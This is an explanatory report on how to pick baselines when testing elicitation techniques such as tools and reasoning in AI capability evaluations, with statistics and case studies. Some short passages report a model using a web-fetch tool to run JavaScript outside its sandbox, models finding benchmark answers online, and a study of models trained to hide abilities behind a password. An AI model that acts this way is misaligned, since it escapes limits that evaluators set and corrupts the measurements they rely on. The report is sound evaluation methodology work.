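# Choosing Baselines for Testing Elicitation Techniques

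## What an elicitation experiment compares

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model a fixed set of tasks, such as programming exercises or chemistry questions, grade each attempt, and report the share of tasks it solved. Businesses use these scores to choose between models. Developers and governments also use them to judge whether a model could do serious harm, such as helping someone break into a computer network, and a score that is too low is dangerous when used for that purpose.

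A model can score too low for mundane reasons even when it has the ability being tested. It may misread an ambiguous instruction, give the right answer in a form that the grading program rejects, refuse a harmless question, or reach its text limit halfway through a long job. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper from the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, studies an extreme case. The researchers deliberately trained language models to hide an ability until the prompt contained a password, then measured how well various techniques brought it out. As real precedents, they note numerous cases in which people have drawn latent abilities out of a model, sometimes long after its release.

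Elicitation means bringing out such abilities. An elicitation technique is any change someone makes after a model's main training to get it to show more of its ability, and a model is under-elicited if simple fixes to the prompt, settings or answer format would raise its score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025). Evaluators can write prompts that push the model to break a task into parts, give it tools, have it produce several answers and keep the best one, or set several copies of the model to criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques raised performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

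This report often refers to tools, reasoning tokens and scaffolds. A tool is a program that a model can call while it works, such as a web search or a Python interpreter. With an interpreter, the model writes code, the interpreter runs it, and the output is added to the text that the model reads next. Reasoning tokens are text that a model writes to work through a problem before it answers (a token is a word or a piece of one). Users can limit this text or switch it off in many models. Some models accept an effort level and others a number of tokens, so AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, converts between the two for certain models, from 2,048 tokens at minimal effort to 32,000 at the maximum. A scaffold is the program around a model that calls it repeatedly, runs its tools and manages its context, which is the text available to the model at each step. A US government notice in the Federal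 Register (2026) similarly describes an AI agent as at least one model plus scaffolding software that equips it with tools.

### What would have happened otherwise

In a hypothetical experiment, a team has 200 tasks, and its current setup solves 100 of them (50%). The team adds a tool that lets the model run Python code, changes nothing else, and runs the same 200 tasks again. The model now solves 120 (60%).

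The 60% on its own is no evidence for the tool, since the model might have scored 60% anyway. To learn anything about Python, the team needs a baseline, the condition with which it compares the technique's score. Uplift is the technique's score minus the baseline's score on the same tasks, here 10 percentage points. (The word has a second use in this field. "Human uplift studies" measure how much an AI system helps people to carry out a task.)

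A baseline is meant to show what would have happened otherwise. Clinical researchers have debated how to choose one for much longer than AI evaluators have. Their standard reference is *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), a guideline that the International Conference on Harmonisation wrote for the drug regulators of the European Union, Japan and the United States. It says a control group shows how the patients would have fared without the new treatment, or with a different one that doctors already know to be effective. The choice between these two comparisons matters because a new drug can outperform a placebo in one sound trial and do worse than an existing drug in another.

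Two other kinds of number are often mistaken for baselines. One is the human reference score that comes with many benchmarks (published sets of tasks with scoring rules). If the team knows how many of the 200 tasks a specialist can solve, it can judge whether 60% is a strong performance or a poor one. But it still can't tell what the model would have scored without Python, because the specialist's score is the same whether or not the tool helped the model.

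Using an older result as the baseline can distort the comparison, even if it comes from the same tasks and the same model. The team could take the 50% from a six-month-old report and run only the new condition, which would halve the cost. But since then, the company that serves the model may have changed its configuration, and a colleague may have repaired the grading program or reworded the prompt. The 10-point difference would then include the effects of those changes as well as the effect of Python. ICH has the same concern about historical controls, meaning patients from earlier studies, and considers the design usable "only in unusual circumstances". It prefers a concurrent control, which comes from the same population and goes through the trial over the same period. For a model, this means running both conditions now, with one model version and one grader.

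Luck also affects scores, because language models normally pick their words with some randomness. *evalci* (2026), a paper that introduces a software library for evaluation statistics, warns that two runs of one model can produce scores further apart than the published gap between two rival models. If an old report gives only a single percentage from a single run, nobody can work out how much luck affected that score.

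### Three questions behind "does it work?"

People who ask whether the Python tool works may want to know any of three things, and the right comparison depends on which.

The team may want to know whether the tool causes the gain. To find out, it needs a removal baseline, which is the same system with only the tested technique taken out. Any other difference between the two systems could also affect the result. Suppose the team rewrote its general instructions at the same time as it added Python. The 10 points would then be the combined effect of the tool and the new instructions, and further analysis of those two scores could not separate them. The nearest medical design is what ICH calls an add-on study, in which every patient gets the standard therapy plus either the new drug or a placebo.

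The team may want to know whether to adopt the tool. The relevant comparison is then with the setup it would otherwise keep using, called the current-practice baseline. In the invented experiment, this is the same as the removal baseline because the current setup is the system without Python. The two differ when a team tests a new scaffold, because it usually has an old scaffold in service, while a removal baseline would use the bare model, which nobody there was going to use. Python calls also take tokens, time and money, which the team could have spent on, for example, letting the model try each task again. An equal-cost baseline gives a simpler method the same budget as the technique. Python may well cause a 10-point gain and still not be worth adopting, if the simpler method gains as much on that budget.

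Evaluators may instead want to know how capable the model can be made. This is the usual question when the worry is dangerous ability, and it calls for the highest score someone could reach rather than the difference between two conditions. METR (2024), a group that evaluates advanced models, advises giving the model the best available scaffolding and tools, including at least the ability to reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context. METR offered these recommendations as informed guesses, since it had not yet run a full evaluation this way. An evaluator with this aim may change five things at once without learning which one helped. The useful points of reference are the best score anyone has obtained on the tasks and the best score the tasks allow. The invented 60% is only a lower limit, since the model reached it with Python and might score well above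 it with a better scaffold. AISI adds that the answer depends on who does the eliciting, since malicious users differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford.

Some trials outside AI address more than one of these questions and use a different comparison for each. *Study protocol for a randomized controlled trial of RealConsent2.0* concerns a web programme that encourages young men to step in as bystanders in situations involving alcohol. The investigators ask whether the programme works and whether it works better than its first version. To answer the first question, they chose a control programme, also online, that occupies participants' attention in a similar way. The second question requires a comparison with the first version.

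### The same 200 tasks, twice

The uplift of 10 points is a net figure. With Python, the model solved 30 tasks it had failed before and failed 10 it had solved before. The results on the other 160 were the same both times. Some of these changes could be luck.

Score each task by what changed: +1 for a task gained, −1 for a task lost, 0 otherwise. Write b for the number gained, c for the number lost and n for the number of tasks. The average change is (b − c)/n, which is 20/200, the 10 points again. Its uncertainty depends on how widely the individual changes scatter. Since +1 and −1 both square to 1, the average squared change is (b + c)/n. Subtracting the square of the average change gives the variance, and dividing that by n and taking the square root gives the standard error, a measure of how far the result would typically move if the team drew another 200 tasks of the same kind:

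standard error = sqrt(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

*Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* credits the interval based on this formula to the statistician D. G. Altman, in 1991. In the invented experiment, b + c is 40 and (b − c)²/n is 400/200, or 2, so the standard error is √38/200, which is about 0.031, or 3.1 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from roughly 4 points to 16. The tool very probably helps on tasks like these, but how much it helps is much less certain.

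Suppose instead that the team had used separate tasks, 200 for the current setup and another 200 for the version with Python, and had got the same scores of 50% and 60%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the arithmetic for both designs. With separate tasks, the variances of the two scores add, so the standard error is sqrt(0.5 × 0.5/200 + 0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 4.9 points. The interval then runs from just above 0 to almost 20 points. To bring the standard error back to 3.1 points, the team would need about 516 tasks in each set, or more than a thousand runs, compared with 400 for the shared set.

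*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates the reason with school exams, using the same percentages. If one candidate scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both sit the same exam, its difficulty can't explain the 10-point difference, so the difference is stronger evidence that one candidate is better. Tasks also vary in difficulty, so when each condition has its own tasks, either side may get easier ones by chance. When the conditions share tasks, an easy set raises both scores, and the effect mostly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In Miller's formula, the reduction in variance equals twice the covariance of the two sets of scores, so it is large when the same tasks are hard under both conditions. The correlation in the invented experiment is about 0.6. Miller describes the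 reduction as "free", which is fair because the team has to run both conditions anyway.

This kind of pairing suits models better than people. As Wang points out, humans cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts and doctors cannot undo a treatment, whereas a model can attempt the same task from a clean start as many times as the budget allows. Wang also compared many pairs of models across many evaluations and derived a rule of thumb for the standard error of a paired comparison. For 200 tasks with half of them solved, the rule gives about 3.5 points, so the invented experiment's standard error of 3.1 points is realistic.

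Python probably didn't cause all 30 gains and 10 losses. If the team ran the current setup twice, some tasks would also switch from failure to success and others from success to failure, purely because the model writes something different each time. Wang calls this prediction noise, as distinct from data noise, which comes from which tasks happen to be in the set, and finds that prediction noise is typically the larger of the two in paired comparisons. Averaging over repeated runs reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half need to differ by about 11 points before an unpaired comparison can tell them apart at the usual 5% level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

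Repeating each question makes a score less variable, but with diminishing returns. In Miller's example for a single model's score, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because repeats don't remove the variance that comes from which tasks happen to be chosen. Miller also warns against lowering the model's randomness setting to get steadier scores, since this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance between questions.

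A direct check is to compare two identical conditions, where the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, on two samples from the same model. The team could run its setup without Python twice. If the two scores differ by 6 points, a 10-point gain with Python is weaker evidence that the tool helps.

The formula also assumes that the 200 tasks are independent, which often isn't true. If the tasks are five questions about each of 40 data files, a model that cannot open one file will fail all five questions about it. Miller measured this effect on scores from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. An interval of 4 to 16 could therefore be far too narrow. Underestimated standard errors seem to be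 common. Messing (2026), as cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

The interval describes the uplift over the same setup without Python. Even with a thousand more tasks, it would not measure the uplift over a rival scaffold or over spending the same money on second attempts, so this arithmetic can't show whether the team chose the right baseline.

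### What public guidance asks

AISI built its protocol as a checklist for its own research teams, to make their elicitation experiments easier to reproduce and compare. The items on scientific rigour include "an appropriate baseline", a specific type of analysis and a pilot study. The protocol also requires researchers to report negative results as well as positive ones, and to fix egregious failures in their prompts and scaffolds. AISI's post refers readers to a full checklist but does not explain what makes a baseline appropriate. One researcher could compare the Python tool with the same system without Python, another could compare it with equal spending on repeated attempts, and both could believe they had complied.

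The most detailed official text is *Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of nine countries and the European Union. It wrote the document for third-party evaluators, organisations that test AI systems on behalf of businesses and governments. The document builds on a draft that NIST, the US standards agency, presented in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and opened for comment in January 2026.

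The network gives specific guidance on how to carry out elicitation. It tells evaluators how to revise prompts, which settings to record, why to run several trials of each item, and why to keep the tasks used for the final score separate from those used for tuning. It does not tell them what to compare a technique with. It mostly uses "baseline" to mean a human or AI reference score that helps readers judge whether 10% on some benchmark is good or bad. It comes closest in a passage on comparability, which says that evaluators who want to know whether a particular prompt works better should hold prompts and settings constant, while those who want to know what a model is capable of need to draw out its best performance. This is close to the distinction between asking what causes a gain and asking how capable a model can be made, but the network applies it only to how strictly evaluators should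 standardise their prompts.

The document's scope is part of the explanation. It covers automated evaluations, where a program or another model does the grading, and assumes that the evaluator is using existing tests. It leaves out the interpretation of results and agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools or works through long tasks, though the network expects many of its practices to carry over to agentic evaluations. An experiment with a Python tool is therefore borderline or out of scope. The network also excludes human uplift studies, but it does name their comparison, a "status quo" such as an internet search. It names no equivalent for elicitation.

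It would be unreasonable to expect a single correct baseline from any of these bodies. ICH states that no type of control group is adequate in every situation. It then sets out which types are useful in which situations, which neither AISI's post nor the network's document attempts. Behavioural medicine later had a similar argument. According to *Clinician's Guide to Evaluating and Developing eHealth Interventions for Mental Health*, disagreement over comparison groups grew serious enough that the US National Institutes of Health convened an expert panel, which produced a model for choosing them. The RealConsent investigators used that model.

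Medical researchers also expect each other to justify the choice of comparator in writing before the trial starts. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guideline for trial protocols, recommends that protocols give a clear rationale for the comparator and, if it is usual care, describe that care. In two samples of protocols from 2016, only 76% and 83% explained the choice.

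## The model without the tool

The removal baseline for a Python tool is the same system with only Python removed. This is harder than it sounds because adding a tool brings other changes, and the team has to decide which of them to undo.

In the usual arrangement, described in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), the model works in turns, and any code it writes runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that returns the printed output or an error message. Variables stay in the sandbox's memory, so later code can use them. The process stops when the model gives a final answer or runs out of turns. In the paper's no-tool setting, the model may not write code and writes its whole solution in words.

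Disallowing code removes the calculations, along with the error messages, the stored variables and most of the reason for having several turns. The team would normally delete the instructions for calling Python too, and the model will probably write less. If the developer trained the model to use tools, the effects of that training remain. Any of these differences could account for part of the 10-point uplift in the invented experiment, and "without the tool" can mean at least five conditions that handle them differently.

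### Keeping the loop or the description

The simplest condition gives the model no tool and one reply. Many people without a tool would use the model this way, so it can be a sensible current-practice baseline. But it is a weak removal baseline. If the model scores 50% in this condition and 60% with Python in a loop, the gain might come from running code, or merely from having several turns to notice a mistake.

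Running the same loop without the tool rules out the extra turns as the explanation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used such a loop for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from dozens of subjects, and for HealthBench, which tests medical answers. The models' only tool was one for submitting an answer. After each submission, the program told them the answer had been saved and invited them to refine it or try something different. They could submit up to 999 times, but a second model ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row. In another version, the program also told them whether each answer was right.

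Repeated submission improved scores on every benchmark where the researchers studied it, including the two without tools. Larger token budgets also helped substantially on Humanity's Last Exam. So a loop can raise a model's score even without a tool, and anyone who compares a model using a tool in a loop with a model replying once will credit the tool with the loop's gain.

A third condition leaves the tool's description in the prompt and lets the model call it, but the call does nothing. This is the closest equivalent to a placebo, and it tests whether the description, or the act of stopping to make a call, is enough to raise the score. Sometimes it is, as in the results Anthropic published in 2025 for a "think" tool, which the model calls with a thought as the input. As the programmer Simon Willison pointed out, the tool "does nothing at all"; the only effect of calling it is that the model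 has written the thought down. On simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 81.2% with the tool and 78.3% without it.

That gain is real, since the tool's purpose was to give the model somewhere to reason between actions. But a tool that runs a program, such as a database search, might also raise the score a few points just by giving the model somewhere to reason, and a comparison with no tool would not reveal that cause. The instructions mattered too. On a harder set of airline tasks, the score rose from 37.0% to 57.0% when the model had both the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason, and it rose less with the tool alone.

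A disabled tool can also make the baseline too low. If every call to Python returns an error, the model may waste its turns retrying and score lower than it would if its prompt had never mentioned Python.

Error messages need a separate test, because they can account for much of a tool's benefit. *Integrating Performance Tools in Model Reasoning for GPU Kernel Optimization* (2025) gave models six tools for speeding up programs that run on graphics processors, then removed one tool at a time. Only removing the tool that ran and timed the model's code made much difference. Without it, the model could not check whether its code compiled, and some of its final answers failed to compile. To test the two functions separately, a team could return the compiler's errors but withhold the timings.

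### Imagining the tool's output

In the fourth condition, the model writes the code and then has to guess the result. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) used this condition in *PAL* (Program-Aided Language Models) to test whether Python helps because the model writes its reasoning as a program or because an interpreter runs the program. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, on 1,319 school-level word problems from GSM8K. When an interpreter was available, the prompt contained a few worked examples, each solved by a short Python program with no final answer. Codex wrote a similar program for each new problem, and the interpreter ran it once, at the end. Codex never saw the output, so extra turns and error messages could not have helped it.

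Codex solved 72.0% of the problems when it wrote a program and an interpreter ran it. For comparison, the researchers added the final answer to each worked example, so that Codex had to write the program and then state the result itself. It solved 23.2%, little better than the 19.7% it solved when prompted to answer immediately. The researchers concluded that the main benefit came from working with the interpreter and not only from a better prompt.

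But Codex also solved 65.6% when it reasoned in ordinary words. The uplift is therefore 48.8 points over having Codex guess its program's output and 6.4 points over reasoning in words, and someone could reasonably call either baseline "the method without the interpreter". The 48.8-point uplift shows that writing a program is not enough by itself, but it greatly overstates what a user gains, because nobody without an interpreter would have a model write a program and guess what it prints.

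In a more recent experiment, the measured benefit of Python also depended on the baseline. *Chain of Methodologies* (2025) tested a prompting method on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The full method, which ran the model's Python code, scored 25.4%. It scored 14.1% when the model had to guess its code's output and 23.3% when the model wrote no code. Running Python therefore added 11.3 points over the first baseline and 2.1 points over the second.

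Further tests by Gao and colleagues show that the interpreter's value depends heavily on the prompt and the model. When the worked examples put each solution on a single line of code, Codex solved 47.8% of problems, far below its score for reasoning in words, even though the interpreter was still running the code. Switching from reasoning in words to writing programs lowered the score of text-davinci-001, an older model with weak coding ability, from 26.5% to 8.6%. The same switch raised the score of its successor, text-davinci-002, from 46.9% to 65.8%. An uplift measured on one model is therefore poor evidence about the uplift on another, even within the same family.

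### Blocking the calls of a model trained with tools

The fifth condition applies to models that learned to use tools in training. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, started from GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. They prompted GPT-J to insert tool calls into ordinary web text, ran the calls, and kept only those that helped the model predict the words that came next. They measured this with the model's loss, which is lower when its predictions are better. They kept a call if

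min(loss with no call, loss with the call but no result) − loss with the call and its result ≥ a fixed threshold

The result of a call therefore had to be useful in itself, so a call that helped just by being there, like a call to the "think" tool, would fail. The researchers then trained GPT-J further on the text that included the surviving calls, and named the trained model Toolformer.

Comparing Toolformer only with the original GPT-J would have mixed the effect of the tools with the effect of the extra training. The Toolformer paper added two conditions to separate these effects. One was GPT-J trained on the same web text without the tool calls. The other was Toolformer with its calls blocked by giving zero probability to the marker that opens a call. The results below, in per cent, are for ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, and for German questions about English passages.

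| Condition | ASDiv | German questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-J | 7.5 | 16.5 |
| GPT-J trained on the same text without calls | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Toolformer with calls blocked | 14.8 | 11.9 |
| Toolformer | 40.4 | 13.5 |

On ASDiv, Toolformer beat the original model by 32.9 points. Further training on web text accounts for 2.1 of these points, and including tool calls in that text accounts for another 5.2. Schick and colleagues suspect that training on many worked calculations improved the model's own arithmetic. The remaining 25.6 points come from using the tools.

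On the German questions, the choice of baseline reverses the result. Toolformer scores 1.6 points higher with tools than without them, but even with tools it scores 3.0 points lower than the original GPT-J, mainly because the extra training damaged its German. GPT-J is therefore the better choice for someone deciding whether to switch to Toolformer for German questions, though someone already using Toolformer gets better results with the tools on.

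Blocking a trained model's tool calls shows how much it depends on its tools. Finding out how good the model would have been if it had trained without them takes a second training run. *Computational Thinking Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports both tests. The researchers trained one version on the same questions with reasoning in words only, and separately disabled code execution in the version that had trained with code. Each change lowered the results. Outside evaluators of a commercial model can usually only disable the tool. They should expect this to exaggerate the tool's benefit somewhat, because a model trained to hand its arithmetic to Python may have had less practice at doing arithmetic itself. The GPU researchers avoided a related problem by not testing their models with a single tool, since their training data contained no examples with only one tool available.

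For the team in the invented experiment, the best default is the same loop without Python, with the same budget and the same prompt apart from the description of Python. *AutoformBench* (2026), which tests whether models can translate advanced mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, gives an example of a strict comparison. To measure how much a textbook helps, it ran two models on all 341 tasks with and without one, keeping the workspace, model settings, tools, budget, stopping rule and grader the same. The other "off" conditions are useful once the team has found a gain and wants to know where it came from.

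### Scores with and without tools in model reports

Developers often publish two scores for the same model, one with tools and one without. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports both for Humanity's Last Exam. Fable and Mythos are versions of one model with different safeguards, and that model answered 60.9% of the questions correctly without tools and 65.0% with them. The benchmark has 2,500 questions, so the 4.1-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

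Both runs had the same thinking setting, million-token limit and grader model. The run with tools added four at once: web search, a tool for fetching web pages, code execution, and a way for the model to call tools from within its code. The 4.1-point difference is for all four together, so the two scores don't show whether search or code mattered more. Removing one tool at a time would help separate their effects. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) did so for a small model, and found that losing the search engine cut accuracy on factual questions by 32.5%, while the code interpreter accounted for 17.7% of its performance in mathematics. The two runs may also have used different numbers of tokens within the shared limit, and McFadyen and colleagues found that extra tokens can raise scores on this exam even without tools.

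Other reports hold less constant between runs. A web page about the benchmark, *Humanity’s Last Exam*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. It lists a budget of up to 3 million tokens, with the context regularly summarised, only for the run with tools. Part of the 7.9-point gain may therefore come from the larger budget. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported a much bigger difference for its V4-Pro-0813 model, but LLM Reference’s *HLE With Tools* notes that DeepSeek did not describe the tools.

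| Model | Test | No tools (%) | With tools (%) | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Humanity's Last Exam | 60.9 | 65.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 57.8 | 63.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 56.6 | 63.6 | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Humanity's Last Exam | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | Humanity's Last Exam | 42.7 | 60.0 | 17.3 |
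| Claude Fable 5.1 | Chartography | 42.6 | 86.2 | 43.6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | ArXivMath | 91.3 | 93.9 | 2.6 |

Ranking the tool sets by the last column would be a mistake, because uplift also depends on how well each model scores without tools. DeepSeek has the largest uplift on Humanity's Last Exam partly because it has the lowest score without tools, which leaves more questions that tools could help it answer. Mythos 5.1 had little room to improve on ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level mathematics problems. It tried each problem four times, and without tools it missed only 17 of the 196 attempts, so even perfect tools could not have added more than about 9 points. The actual uplift was five more correct answers.

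Chartography tests how well models read values from specialised charts. When the model had software for cropping the image and a container, a small isolated computer where it could analyse the file with code, its score doubled. Tools also narrowed the differences between models, with Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 falling from 13.0 points to 3.2. The scores without tools are better for comparing how well the models read a chart directly, but the scores with tools are more useful to a company that wants to extract data from charts.

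### Tasks that need some tool

Some tasks have no meaningful score without tools. Terminal-Bench 4.0 consists of 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, and Anthropic's system card reports no score for it without tools. A model that can't enter commands would score zero whatever its ability, so the uplift from a command line, or shell, would equal the full score, which is 55.8 points for Fable 5.1.

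The useful baseline here is the smallest set of tools that makes the tasks possible. For Terminal-Bench that is probably a plain shell, and the evaluator can then measure how much a file editor or web search improves the score. The measured improvement depends on which tools are in the baseline. A separate Python tool may add 10 points for a model that has no other way to run code, but almost nothing for a model with a shell, which can already run Python.

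*AutoformBench* compares two setups above such a minimum. Both included Lean, which the tasks require. Opus 5 solved 211 of the 341 tasks in the benchmark's own loop and 218 in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for coding agents, which has its own tools for reading, searching and editing files. The researchers had switched off Claude Code's shell, web access and helper agents. They attribute its small advantage mainly to efficiency and persistence, because the model used much the same mathematical strategy in both setups. They also tested the effect of removing tools on a fixed set of 72 problems, with three runs for the full set of tools and one for each reduced set. Each problem counts for 1.4 percentage points, so a small drop in a single run could easily be due to chance.

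Removing tools one at a time can also make useful tools look useless, because when two tools can do the same job, taking away either one changes little. Some of the five GPU tools whose removal made little difference may be able to stand in for each other. The evaluator can check by removing such tools together, or by starting from the minimum and adding one tool at a time.

### Tools that go unused

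A model may have a tool and hardly ever call it. Schick and colleagues tested Toolformer on questions about facts that change over time, and it scored 16.3%, against 12.7% with tool calls blocked. The model called the calendar, which seemed the most relevant tool, on only 0.2% of the questions, and most of the improvement came from the search and question-answering tools. On a second set, with questions such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago, the model called the calendar 54.8% of the time and the score rose from 5.9% to 27.3%. The scores alone could not have shown which tool was responsible, so evaluators should publish how often the model called each tool.

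The uplift over all tasks estimates the effect of making the tool available, including the times when the model ignores it. When calls are rare, people are tempted to look only at the tasks where the model made one. The uplift over those tasks is meant to estimate how much the tool helps when the model uses it. If the model in the invented experiment had called Python on 80 of the 200 tasks, and the net gain of 20 tasks all came from those 80, the uplift would be 10 points over all tasks and 25 points over the tasks with calls.

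The second figure is hard to measure fairly because the model chooses when to call. Toolformer shows how badly this selection can mislead. On T-REx, a set of statements with a missing fact, the model called a tool for 40.3% of the statements under its ordinary settings. It got 53.0% of those right and 44.3% of the rest. The tools seem to be worth about 9 points. With calls blocked, however, it got 34.9% right overall. Blocking changes nothing on the statements where the model wasn't going to make a call, because these settings involve no randomness, so its score there stays at 44.3%. Its blocked score on the others, x, then follows from

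0.403x + 0.597 × 44.3 = 34.9

which gives x ≈ 21. On the statements where it made a call, the tools raised its score from about 21% to 53%, a gain of 32 points. The model had tended to make calls on statements it would otherwise have got wrong.

Selection even made the tools look harmful on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions. The model scored 17.1% on questions where it called a tool and 19.9% where it did not, yet its overall score was slightly higher with tools than without.

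In most current tests the model's output varies from run to run, and the model may call Python only in runs where it gets stuck. Comparing those runs with the average baseline run would understate the tool's value. The team can avoid this by deciding which tasks need calculation before anyone runs the model, and reporting the uplift on all of those tasks, whether or not the model called Python.

A low call rate may also mean that the model is under-elicited. On WebQuestions, Toolformer called a tool for 8.5% of questions, and the tools added 0.4 points over the blocked baseline. When it could start a call whenever the opening marker was among its ten most likely next tokens, even if it wasn't the most likely, it made a call on every question, and the uplift over the same baseline rose to 7.4 points. An evaluator who stopped at the first result would have reported that search hardly helps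 with factual questions.

### Search tools that find the answers

A model with a search tool can score higher by finding the benchmark's answers online. The removal baseline can't separate these gains from legitimate ones, because removing search eliminates both. The evaluator has to restrict the tool or inspect how the model used it.

Schick and colleagues switched off Wikipedia search for T-REx and its companion sets, which take their statements directly from Wikipedia. On the question-answering sets, they switched off the question-answering tool because its makers had trained it on one of those sets. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions and had a second model review every transcript for answers that seemed to come from such sources. Confirmed cases counted as wrong. Three of them would lower the score on the 2,500-question exam by only 0.12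 points, but it is unknown how many cases both the blocklist and the reviewer missed.

Anthropic also found that a model with a fetch tool that accepted any web address could use it to run code, by sending its own JavaScript to public web services that would execute it outside the sandbox. The company therefore limited the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results. If an evaluator had removed code execution but left the unrestricted fetch tool in place, the model could still have run code in the "no code" baseline.

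## The model with reasoning switched off

Letting a model reason before it answers is an elicitation technique, and its natural removal baseline is the same model with reasoning switched off. Reasoning is harder to remove than Python because a model reasons by writing, and it can still do some of that reasoning in the answer it has to write.

### How the switch works

The clearest example is Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models are hybrid, with a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode in one set of weights. In thinking mode, the model writes an opening marker, its reasoning, a closing marker and then the answer. To turn reasoning off, the user adds a control token to the question, or the software ends the prompt with an empty reasoning block, in which the closing marker directly follows the opening one. The model then continues from where its reasoning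 would have ended.

The switch is therefore only a cue in the prompt and doesn't shut down any part of the model. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the cue takes effect. The empty block is four tokens long, and it can influence the answer only through attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers ran fixed texts through Qwen3-8B and placed its internal state on a scale where 0 is its usual non-thinking state and 1 is its thinking state. When they prevented the 5% of heads that attend most to the block from attending to it, the state moved to 0.78, compared with 0.03 when they did the same to a random 5% of heads.

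Commercial developers let users control reasoning through a setting. This may be a token limit, which users may be able to set to zero, or an effort level, the lowest of which may be "none". OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used "none" by default, according to Microsoft's programming reference page *ReasoningEffort type*, while earlier OpenAI models did not accept it.

By late November 2026, reasoning could no longer be switched off in several of the strongest models. The table combines information from two developer guides, Anthropic's *Thinking* and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

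| Models | Lowest reasoning setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | No "off" setting | The model decides how much to reason on each request |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | "between_tools" | No reasoning before the answer, but progress notes between tool calls remain |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | "disabled" | Reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | "low" | Less reasoning |
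| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | "none" | Reasoning off |

Outside evaluators therefore can't build this baseline for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, since they can't switch reasoning off. They can compare more reasoning with less, but that only measures the effect of a larger reasoning budget.

Where the switch does exist, evaluators can easily have reasoning on without noticing. Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't reason unless the user asks for it, whereas Claude Opus 5 reasons unless the user turns it off, so an evaluator who changes only the model's name in a script also changes the reasoning setting. Newer Claude models also return an empty reasoning field by default, even when the model has reasoned and the user has paid for it, so an empty field doesn't prove that reasoning was off. OpenAI's earlier guide, *Reasoning models*, explains that each response includes a count of the reasoning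 tokens used. Evaluators should record that count where they can get it.

Turning reasoning off can also change other things. Claude Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 accept "disabled" only at high effort or below, so comparing reasoning at maximum effort with no reasoning also changes the effort level. OpenAI's GPT-6 models accept a randomness setting only when reasoning is off. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as plain text when reasoning is off, and a scaffold would probably fail to run that call.

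The team testing the Python tool could run into this by accident. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call functions through the older of OpenAI's two interfaces only with reasoning set to "none". If the team used that interface and left reasoning on in the run without Python, the two runs would differ in reasoning as well as tool access. The 10-point uplift would then be the gain from adding Python minus the loss from switching off reasoning.

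### Three baselines with the same name

Evaluators use "no reasoning" for at least three different conditions.

A free-length baseline runs the model with reasoning off and no limit on answer length. Comparing its score with the reasoning-on score isolates the effect a user gets by turning reasoning on. Any working the model writes in its answer confounds this comparison.

With an answer-only baseline, the model also can't write out its working. It has to give the number or letter straight away, so the comparison measures the effect of all written reasoning, wherever the model would have put it. But a model that has rarely had to answer this way may do badly just because the format is unfamiliar. The method also suits only short answers, because a program or an essay can contain its own working.

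A separate-model baseline uses a different model that was never trained to reason at length. The comparison is meant to measure the whole effect of reasoning, including the training for it, but it also includes the effects of every other difference between the two models, such as their size, age and training data.

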